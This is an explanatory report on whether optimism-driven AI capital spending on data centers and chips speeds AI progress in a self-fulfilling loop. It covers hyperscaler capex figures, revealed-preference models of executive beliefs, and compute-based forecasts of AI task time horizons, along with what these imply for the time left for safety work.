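# Self-fulfilling optimism in AI capital spending and the time it leaves for safety work

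## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets. In the AI industry these are mainly data centers and their chips, power and cooling equipment, and spending on them approaches $1 trillion a year. The companies spending this money expect AI to advance quickly and repay the investment. The spending also gives AI developers more computing power, which helps AI advance, so the companies' optimism may be helping to bring about what they expect. People call the boom self-fulfilling for this reason, but the term covers several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

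### From money to models

A few very large cloud companies, called hyperscalers, own most AI data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power ("compute") at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Younger companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, often rent their compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon.

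The big technology companies used to pay for such projects from the cash their businesses generated. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift toward debt, including more than $200 billion of outstanding loans to AI-related firms from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. In June 2026, an analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The spending therefore depends on the beliefs of lenders and shareholders as well as those of executives.

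Turning money into working chips takes time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, $10 billion buys a little under a quarter of a gigawatt. The sites in that database need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own disclosures, that the company had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

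Much of this compute never trains a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Labs use some of their compute to serve customers and the rest for R&D, which includes training and experiments. At OpenAI, the split between the two was roughly even in 2025. Most R&D compute goes to experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. If OpenAI's proportion was the same in 2025, about $5 of every $100 it spent on compute that year went into the final training of released models.

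The experiments are one source of algorithmic progress, meaning methods that give the same performance for less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the historical gain from such methods at a factor of two to six a year. Researchers would presumably have found some of these improvements without a spending boom, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress during the boom the spending caused.

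### Three links

The claim combines three effects: optimism about AI raises spending, spending speeds up AI progress, and progress raises optimism. Each effect could be strong or weak independently of the others.

The labs are the clearest case of the link from beliefs to spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that investors' expectations finance the labs' budgets more than current revenue does. They also note that researchers still lack a credible estimate of how a lab's financing costs respond when its models improve. Lenders and shareholders also hold different beliefs. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charge AI firms almost the same interest margin as other borrowers (6.2 percentage points against 6.1), while share prices imply outsized future returns, so either the lenders are underestimating the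 risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits.

The link from spending to progress is weaker than one would expect from the headline totals, because much of the compute goes to customers, advertising systems and other uses.

Financial markets offer some evidence that AI progress changes investors' beliefs. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks companies by how closely their share prices move with growth in AI use. Around releases of frontier models, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjustment for standard risk factors. This is good evidence that investors revise their views about who will gain from AI, but weaker evidence that they become more optimistic overall, because the measure compares one group of shares with another.

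Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at US government bonds around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which the date for general AI on a public forecasting site moved earlier. So investors did react to news about progress, but yields moved in the opposite direction from standard theory, in which expecting faster growth raises them. Investors may have expected slower growth in consumption, or seen a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or an end to scarcity. They may also have expected AI gains to go to wealthy households that save a lot, or faster growth to make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi do not think they can tell from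 their data which of these explanations is right.

### The elasticity test

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other inputs held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, and the same calculation gives a simple test for the three links. The numbers below are made up for this report to illustrate the test.

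Let optimism mean the amount of AI progress that investors and executives expect by some fixed date. Suppose that 1% more optimism raises spending by 0.8%, that 1% more spending raises progress by 0.5%, and that 1% more progress raises optimism by 0.5%. The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Now suppose something outside the loop lifts optimism by 10% and keeps it there. Spending rises by 8% and progress by 4%, which adds another 2% to optimism. That 2% goes round the loop and adds 0.4%, the next round adds 0.08%, and so on. The sum is

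final rise = initial rise ÷ (1 − product) = 10% ÷ 0.8 = 12.5%.

Spending ends 10% higher and progress 5% higher. With a product of 0.2, the loop exists, but most of the final optimism still comes from the original push. As the product approaches 1, the loop accounts for more of it.

| Product of the three elasticities | Where a 10% rise in optimism ends | Part that the loop adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 2.5 points |
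| 0.5 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 50% | 40 points |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90 points |

Near 1, a small error in one elasticity makes a very large difference to the answer. At 1 or above the rounds no longer shrink and the sum has no limit, so optimism would keep growing until a shortage of power, chips or willing lenders weakened one of the links. (The formula also adds percentages that really compound. Exact compounding gives 12.7% in the first row, which hardly matters, and about 159% in the last, which does.)

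The test has other limits. A round of the loop takes years if it needs new data centers, so the 12.5% is an eventual level, not a forecast for next year. The elasticities can also change over that time as bottlenecks appear. Finally, optimism can reinforce itself without AI progress, for instance when rising share prices persuade people to buy, so a low product for these three links does not rule out a strong bubble in shares. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add up the strength of every loop in their models.

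They also use their own threshold of 1 to answer a different question, which is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute stopped growing. They roughly calculate that this would require a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and the recent figure is about 9%. They have not yet estimated the version of the model in which AI's economic returns pay for more compute.

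### Four cases that look alike

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) coined the term for "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a new way, until their actions make the false idea true. In his fictional example, set in 1932, a false rumor that a bank is insolvent leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not alter its orbit. Merton also noted that such beliefs are hard to dislodge because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. An investor who cites fast AI progress in 2028 to vindicate a bet made in 2025 could be making the same mistake.

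A belief is self-fulfilling when someone acts on it and the action makes it true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposed testing for this by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If the outcome would have been the same, the belief only reflected reality. In education, researchers can run this test directly by telling teachers that some randomly chosen pupils have special promise and comparing those pupils' later results with their classmates'. Researchers can't randomly assign optimism to data center builders, so they need to estimate the three links separately.

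Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved misunderstand their own part in the process. Many AI executives would not meet this condition, because they know that their spending drives progress, and for them the forecast is closer to a plan. The condition better fits an outside investor who extends a chart of AI capabilities without noticing that investors' money affects the trend. From here on, a self-fulfilling belief means one that causes an outcome that would not have happened without it, whether or not the believers understand this.

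An example with dates shows how the four cases differ. Suppose that AI would match human experts in 60 months without the extra optimism, and that the boom makes progress 5% faster. AI would then match them in about month 57.

| Case | Forecast: AI matches experts within... | With the boom | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct foresight | 66 months | True | True |
| Self-fulfilling belief | 58 months | True | False |
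| Self-reinforcing belief | 48 months | False, but the date moves 3 months closer | False |
| Plain error | 48 months, and the spending buys no progress | False, and the date does not move | False |

The label "self-fulfilling" applies to a particular forecast, not to the boom as a whole. A weak loop is enough to fulfill a forecast that was nearly right anyway, but a bolder forecast needs a stronger loop. With the elasticities above, when people expect 10% more progress, the spending they add produces only 4% more, so their belief increases progress but not by enough to make the forecast true. Halfway through the boom, an observer sees much the same thing in every row, with heavy spending, improving models and confident investors. Even in the last row, models may keep improving for reasons unrelated to the extra money.

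Merton called the opposite case a suicidal prophecy, a belief whose effects prevent what it predicts. A building boom that turned the public against data centers would partly fit this definition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects that local opposition ended in the first three months of 2026.

### Which forecast is supposed to come true

At least four different predictions are called AI optimism: that AI companies' shares will be worth a lot, that there will be a very large stock of data centers and chips, that AI will earn high revenue, and that AI will match human experts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) arranges similar stages in a chain, from finance to infrastructure to capability to productivity, with hopes for productivity feeding back into finance. Herrera does not test this conceptual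 framework on data, but it makes clear that one stage can advance quickly without the next one following.

Belief can fulfill the prediction about share prices most directly, because buying raises the price. Biggs describes how this works for a while in an investment bubble, where later investors' money provides the returns promised to earlier ones, until new money stops coming in and the belief turns out false. Assets are overvalued when their prices are higher than their actual future returns justify.

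The prediction of a large capital stock is nearly as easy to fulfill, since it mostly requires spending the money. Maintaining the stock is harder because the hardware has to be replaced. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $7 billion a year if its computing hardware lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. The existence of the buildings also doesn't show that they were worth building. Overbuilding means investing beyond the level that would maximize total economic benefit, and it can occur even when every chip is in use.

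Revenue is a better check on optimism because it depends on customers, but it is an imperfect one. In circular financing, a supplier or cloud company invests in a customer that then buys from it, so some of the revenue comes from the same optimism it seems to confirm. Revenue can also grow without a matching wider benefit. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

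AI could also match experts while the shares do badly. If competition between labs drives prices down, most of the value goes to users, and the companies that paid for the data centers may never recover their costs. "Matching experts" also needs a definition. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that most of the economy would pay for, and they think an acceleration in the narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. The prediction that AI will match experts matters most for safety, because a capability can be just as dangerous if its investors lose money.

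### The safety margin

The safety margin is what people have available before a dangerous capability arrives, and it has three measures. The first is time, in months from now until the capability exists. The second is safety knowledge, meaning the methods for testing, controlling and understanding AI systems that researchers have shown to work by then. The third is resources: the money, staff and compute available for safety work.

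A boom can leave less time for safety work and still increase the total effort put into it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains in capability leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. In the example above, the boom shortens the available time from 60 months to 57. If it also funds 110 safety researchers instead of 100, total effort rises from 6,000 researcher-months to about 6,270. Whether knowledge rises too depends on the work. Ten more people can run more tests, but they cannot shorten a study that has to follow a deployed system for a year, and some questions cannot be answered until researchers have the more capable model.

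## Measuring how far executives' beliefs drive spending

The first of the three links is from optimism to spending, and the spending is easy to measure. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected capital spending figures for Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter reported a forecast of $755 billion for that year and estimated $1,090 billion for 2027.

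| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Total of these four | 150 | 219 | 360 | 690 | 720–740 | 985 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |

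The October figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tracks the four largest spenders. Their combined plans for 2026 have risen by $30–50 billion since the June forecast. Wachter and Wachter built the 2027 column from signed leases, customer contracts and revenue targets, because none of the five companies had yet given a figure for that year. In October, Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars, which is close to the $985 billion in the table. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a larger total for 2026 of $828 billion, which includes SpaceX, leaves out Oracle and takes the top of each company's range.

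Some changes in these figures have nothing to do with beliefs. When Meta raised its 2026 range by $10 billion in April, it gave higher component prices as one reason. Microsoft made its $5 billion cut in October because other companies delivered capacity late. The totals also include ordinary investment such as Amazon's warehouses.

### Inferring beliefs from investment

Wachter and Wachter use a method called revealed preference, which works out what people must expect from what they choose to buy. A company that maximizes its value keeps adding capital until the last dollar just earns the return its investors require. In their model, this gives the AI sector a desired stock of capital:

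desired capital = z × (α × Ω ÷ (r + δ))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Here z is the sector's present productivity, and α is capital's share of output, which they set at 1/3. The required return r is 15% a year, and δ is the share of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, 25%. The remaining term, Ω, captures the hope of a boom, meaning a sudden jump in productivity next year:

Ω = (1 − p) + p × e^((1 − α) × ξ)

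The believed chance of a boom is p, and a boom multiplies productivity by e^ξ. If nobody expects a boom, p is zero, so Ω equals 1 and the term drops out.

To estimate the size of a boom, Wachter and Wachter assume that one happened shortly before 2024 and that the companies expected no others before 2028. Desired capital then rises in proportion to productivity. They treat the $155 billion spent in 2022 as just enough to replace worn-out equipment, which implies an initial stock of 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. If the companies built the whole new stock in the first year and replaced a quarter of it in each of the next three, then

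boom factor = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

For the spending to make sense, executives must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7 times, because the investment would lose money if the rise were smaller.

The factor depends heavily on the 2027 estimate, which supplies 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the same formula would give 2.4. The factor depends even more on when the spending happens. The model puts about half of it in 2024, but the real companies spent most of the money later. In slides on the same work, Wachter and Wachter calculate that moving the build-up to the end of the period raises the factor to between 3.4 and 5.0. The original formula gives 2.0 for Amazon alone and 6.1 for Oracle alone. Both companies are buying much the same technology, so a gap that large presumably reflects Oracle's small starting size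 and its hopes of winning customers more than different views of AI.

Wachter and Wachter then ask what would happen if executives saw a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
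| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter assumed probabilities of 50% because that represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and published forecasts of advanced AI vary widely. The last column shows that yearly investment in the moderate scenario ends up well below the level planned for 2026, even though that scenario assumes the first boom was real. Keeping up the present pace of spending would require further breakthroughs.

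### What a change in belief does by itself

The formula can also show how spending responds when only beliefs change. In an illustrative case with a capital share of 1/3 and a boom size ξ of 0.99, the believed yearly chance of a boom rises from 0 to 50%. Since e^(0.66) is about 1.93, Ω rises from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.93 = 1.47. Raising 1.47 to the power 1.5 gives 1.78, so desired capital rises by about 78% with no change in present productivity. In Wachter and Wachter's model, that takes desired capital from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. A 10% chance of a boom would raise it by 14%, and a 25% chance by 37%.

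Yearly spending changes much more than the desired stock of equipment. Maintaining $1,669 billion of equipment costs about $417 billion a year, while reaching $2,966 billion within one year costs $1,715 billion, or four times as much. If no boom then comes and executives lower their estimate of its chance to 4%, desired capital falls to $1,763 billion. The companies would still own about $2,225 billion of working equipment after a year of wear, so they would have no reason to buy more. Real companies cannot build or stop building that quickly, and Wachter and Wachter assume that from 2029 they close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. Even so, a moderate loss of confidence could cause a steep fall in spending.

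The example also gives a value for the first elasticity in the loop. With a 50% chance of a boom, expected productivity next year is 85% higher and desired capital is 78% higher. For boom probabilities from 0 to 50%, each 1% increase in expected productivity raises desired capital by 0.8% to 0.95%. Over the long run, replacement spending rises by the same percentage as the capital stock. These values describe how a value-maximizing company would respond and do not measure how real executives behave.

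### Optimism and foresight look the same

Several different beliefs would lead to the same investment. In the formula, with the same capital share, each of the following raises desired capital by a factor of 2.7.

| What executives believe | Productivity now | Chance of a boom next year | Size of that boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain has already happened | 2.7 times the old level | 0 | – |
| The gain is certain to come | Unchanged | 100% | 2.7 times |
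| A bigger gain may come | Unchanged | 50% | 4.9 times |

In the first row, companies are responding to progress they have seen. In the other two, they are responding to expectations, which is what matters for a self-fulfilling boom. Investment totals cannot show which row is right. Wachter and Wachter get their answer by assuming the first row for 2024–2027, though they accept in their slides that some of the spending may be in anticipation of later booms.

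The method also assumes that companies invest rationally, so it cannot separate optimism from foresight. As Wachter and Wachter point out, it recovers the productivity gain that managers believe in, which may be larger than the true one. Their slides give three ways this could happen: managers could share in a bubble, they could have bet on the wrong technical path, or each company could be responding sensibly to the others while together they build too much. Managers could also be too cautious and invest less than their real prospects justify. A boom factor of 2.7 is compatible with all four cases in the previous section, from correct foresight to plain error.

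A fall in the return investors require could produce part of the increase without any change in executives' views. If the required return fell from 15% to 10%, desired capital would rise by 22% under the formula. Wachter and Wachter hold the required return fixed when they estimate the boom. They argue that it has probably risen, which would make the implied boom larger.

### What executives say

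Executives' explanations suggest that spending depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on what they expect. In July 2024, an analyst asked Alphabet's managers whether the industry might be overbuilt within a year. Chief executive Sundar Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He reasoned that Alphabet could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in its business, while falling behind in AI would do much more harm.

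A company may build for a boom it considers unlikely if missing the boom would cost much more than overbuilding. Suppose missing a boom would cost Alphabet four times as much as building capacity it didn't need. Building would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a boom was above 20%. An outsider could infer from the spending that Pichai puts the chance above 20%, but not whether he puts it at 25% or 90%.

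A frontier lab has less protection if it builds too much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that with very large purchases of compute, "if you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves". In an example quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that a company that bought $1 trillion of compute and then earned $800 billion in revenue would go bankrupt. Part of him wondered whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold each year, but he would not buy compute on that assumption. Amodei expects AI to earn trillions of dollars before 2030, so he is an optimist whose spending does not rise in line with his beliefs. The elasticity of spending to beliefs is probably higher at a company like Alphabet, which can survive building too much.

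Amodei also described how too much optimism can help research. A lab orders its compute before it knows how much customers will use, and whatever they don't use is left for training and experiments. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. Suppose instead that customers pay only $100 billion. Serving them then takes about $33 billion of compute, which leaves $67 billion for research, a third more than planned. The lab only breaks even, but in the short run its researchers have more compute because it overestimated sales. A second bad year might leave it unable to pay for its compute.

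All of these people were speaking to investors or the public and had reasons to sound confident. In October 2026, with Amazon's cash flow shrinking, its chief executive Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told analysts that the company could fund its plan (quoted by Fitzgerald). He may well believe this, but he had good reason to say it even if he didn't. The reasons executives give for their decisions are probably more informative than the confidence they express.

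### Contracts, cash, rivals and results

**Signed contracts** are the most obvious alternative to belief as an explanation for the spending, because a company can build to fill orders without holding a bold view of AI's future. Sirois (2026), in *Here's What to Expect From AI's Two Biggest 2026 Spenders in 2027*, reports that in mid-2026 Amazon's cloud business had a $496 billion backlog of customer orders and Google's had $460 billion. Jassy said that customers had already reserved most of Amazon's 2027 capacity.

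However, many of those customers are frontier labs. Amazon's contracts include about two gigawatts of its own AI chips for OpenAI and up to five for Anthropic. The chip analyst Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are the final users of about a third of the compute now coming online. The labs get much of their money from investors, so the question for these contracts is how far the beliefs of the labs and their investors, rather than those of Amazon's managers, drive the spending. A contract with a bank or a retailer that pays from current profits would be better evidence of demand that does not depend on optimism about AI.

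*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg count of future spending that the five hyperscalers have already promised, including $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Not all of it is for data centers, and some leases run for 30 years. Because of these commitments, a company that lost faith in AI tomorrow would keep spending for some time. Comparisons of beliefs with spending should therefore use the beliefs executives held when they made the commitments.

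Cash flow explains the start of the boom better than its present stage. Companies with plenty of cash often invest more, whatever they expect, but that can't explain spending that depends on new money from lenders and shareholders. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, shows that Alphabet's operations produced only 13% more cash in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, while its capex more than doubled. In the third quarter, capex equaled 121% of operating cash flow, and Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that Amazon, Meta and SpaceX also spent more on capital investment that quarter than their operations brought in, while Microsoft did not.

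**Imitation of rivals** is harder to rule out. Amodei asked in his interview whether a lab would gain much from buying $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion, and Patel answered that it would if a competitor were buying a trillion. If companies think this way, five large budgets may reflect one company's optimism and the other four's fear of losing to it. Belief would still be a cause of the spending, but the five budgets would not be five independent judgments about AI.

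**Progress already seen** has the strongest recent support. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, reaching $30.7 billion for the quarter, and the unit's operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A manager who expected nothing beyond current demand would still add capacity after a year like that. Past growth is a large part of the explanation but not all of it, because the equipment has to keep earning for years. Jassy told analysts that servers take a little under three years to break even, so managers can't know from 2026 sales whether a server that starts work at the end of that year will keep attracting paying customers until late 2029, as it must to break even.

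Results and contracts could explain a substantial increase in spending without unusual optimism. But the borrowing and long payback periods make the full amount hard to explain without strong expectations about the next few years. It is still unknown how much of that expectation goes beyond the evidence.

### Evidence from finance chiefs

Surveys of other companies offer a more direct test, because they record what managers expected before anyone knew the result. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) used Duke University's quarterly survey of chief financial officers. Higher forecasts of earnings growth went with higher planned and actual investment. The forecasts also contained information not captured by standard measures, including Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by its replacement cost.

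The second part of the study helps distinguish optimism from foresight. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer found that past earnings predicted the officers' mistakes, which would not have been possible if the officers had made full use of what they knew. The pattern suggests that they expected recent trends to continue for too long. Managers therefore appear to invest according to forecasts that contain avoidable errors, and such an error seems most likely at a company whose cloud revenue has just doubled.

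The study does not prove that expectations cause investment. A large new order, for example, will lead a finance chief to raise both the earnings forecast and the investment plan. The survey also covers a broad range of companies making ordinary decisions, while the AI boom depends on a handful of very large companies making bets that last for years. The study makes it plausible that beliefs help drive the AI boom, but it gives no reliable figure for how much.

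### Data that would isolate belief

The best evidence would come from the documents that boards see when they approve a data center. These presumably contain dated forecasts of demand, prices and AI capabilities. Researchers could compare changes in those forecasts with changes in approved capacity across projects with similar customer contracts, financing costs and access to power. They should measure capacity in megawatts, so that they don't mistake rising chip prices for rising confidence, and record how much each order would cost to cancel.

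Even this would not account for good news that raises both forecasts and profits. The cleanest solution is to study an event that changes beliefs without changing the technology, such as a widely reported AI result that turns out to be wrong. If companies that took the report seriously ordered more capacity than similar companies that ignored it, the difference would measure the effect of belief. In surveys of smaller companies, researchers could change beliefs themselves by showing a randomly chosen group of managers an expert forecast of AI progress and tracking their later investment.

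Suppose a false report raised expected AI progress by 10% at one group of companies, and they ordered 5% more capacity than the others. The elasticity would be 0.5, compared with 0.8 in the earlier example of the loop and at most about 0.95 in Wachter and Wachter's model. If the elasticities of the other two links, from spending to progress and from progress back to optimism, are both 0.5, as in the earlier example, a 10% rise in optimism would grow to 11.4% with a first elasticity of 0.5 and to 13.1% with 0.95. A better estimate of the first link would therefore change the result only slightly, unless the other two links are much stronger than assumed.

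## Estimating how much AI progress the spending buys

For capital spending to produce a better AI model, the money has to buy working chips, a frontier lab has to get some of them, and the lab has to use them for research rather than to serve customers. The gain then depends on how much faster progress becomes with the extra research compute. Researchers have more theory and data on this effect than on the earlier steps.

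### From compute to longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long an agent works. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

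Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They start with two equations. The first connects the time horizon, Y, to compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute that goes into training the model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A helps as much as doubling C, so researchers call the product of the two effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

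yearly change in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments speed up research more, and a higher β means that new improvements get harder to find at a faster rate. Economists use the same equation for ideas in general, usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use experimental compute instead, which in effect assumes that a lack of compute holds back research more than a lack of people.

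The derivation has four steps. Each growth rate is a yearly change in a logarithm, so the growth rate of A × C is the sum of the growth rates of A and C.

1. Suppose 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε%. Then growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that A grows in proportion to E^λ ÷ A^β. If algorithms improve too fast for the experiments behind them, this ratio falls and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, it rises. Growth therefore settles where growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes months, because compute is growing so fast.
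3. If labs divide their R&D compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total. This gives growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute.
4. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at steady rates up to 2025. That is only possible in step 3 if ε was steady too. As long as it remains so, time horizons grow in proportion to R&D compute.

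Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. The multiplier is then 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89, so a lasting 1% increase in R&D compute would eventually lengthen the time horizon by 0.89%.

Suppose the growth rate of compute halves, for example from fourfold a year to twofold. The time horizon's doubling time then rises from 7 months to 14, and its yearly growth falls from a factor of 3.3 to 1.8. Going from 10-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, requires four doublings, which would take 56 months instead of 28.

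Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the second equation, giving labor two-thirds of the weight and experiments one-third. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth rate of compute halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The doubling time would be a little under 13 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Step 4 depends on ε being constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each company trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so within each family compute varies while the algorithms stay fixed. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

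A single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, the shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same body of text, so the ratio of training data to model size differed between them. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same predicted training loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. This raised the R² to 0.949.

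This is reasonable support for the first equation, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. Most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The test can't support the second equation because it holds algorithms fixed. The claim that experiments drive better algorithms is still an assumption, and a third factor, such as a growing research staff, could also explain steady growth in both compute and time horizons.

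A curve with diminishing returns (R² = 0.972) fitted the data slightly better than a straight line. If that curve is right, a compute slowdown slows AI progress more, because each further gain in the time horizon needs a larger increase in compute.

### Projected delays and the 2026 measurements

Whitfill and colleagues turned the formula into dates using OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, compute keeps growing at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. With that slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay one-month tasks by seven years. Assuming diminishing returns, it would delay one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two.

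Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months for 35 months and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away arrives after 49 months instead of 42, and one ten doublings away arrives after 105 months instead of 70.

So far, time horizons have grown faster than either projection. METR (2026) updated its estimates in January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days, AI would reach one-month tasks around the start of 2027.

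Growth in compute can't easily explain time horizons that double every 89 days, or grow about 17-fold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's R&D compute and its time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so a 17-fold rise in time horizon would need close to a 17-fold rise in compute. OpenAI's computing power capacity, measured in watts, rose only about threefold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so each watt would have had to deliver more than five times as much computing every year. Either something else sped up progress, or the measure overstates the change.

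Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, probably explains part of the speedup, since labs began to train reasoning models this way at about that time. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of compute. On that view, the labs got a temporary boost by moving compute into a method that had used little of it, and further gains would again depend on getting more compute.

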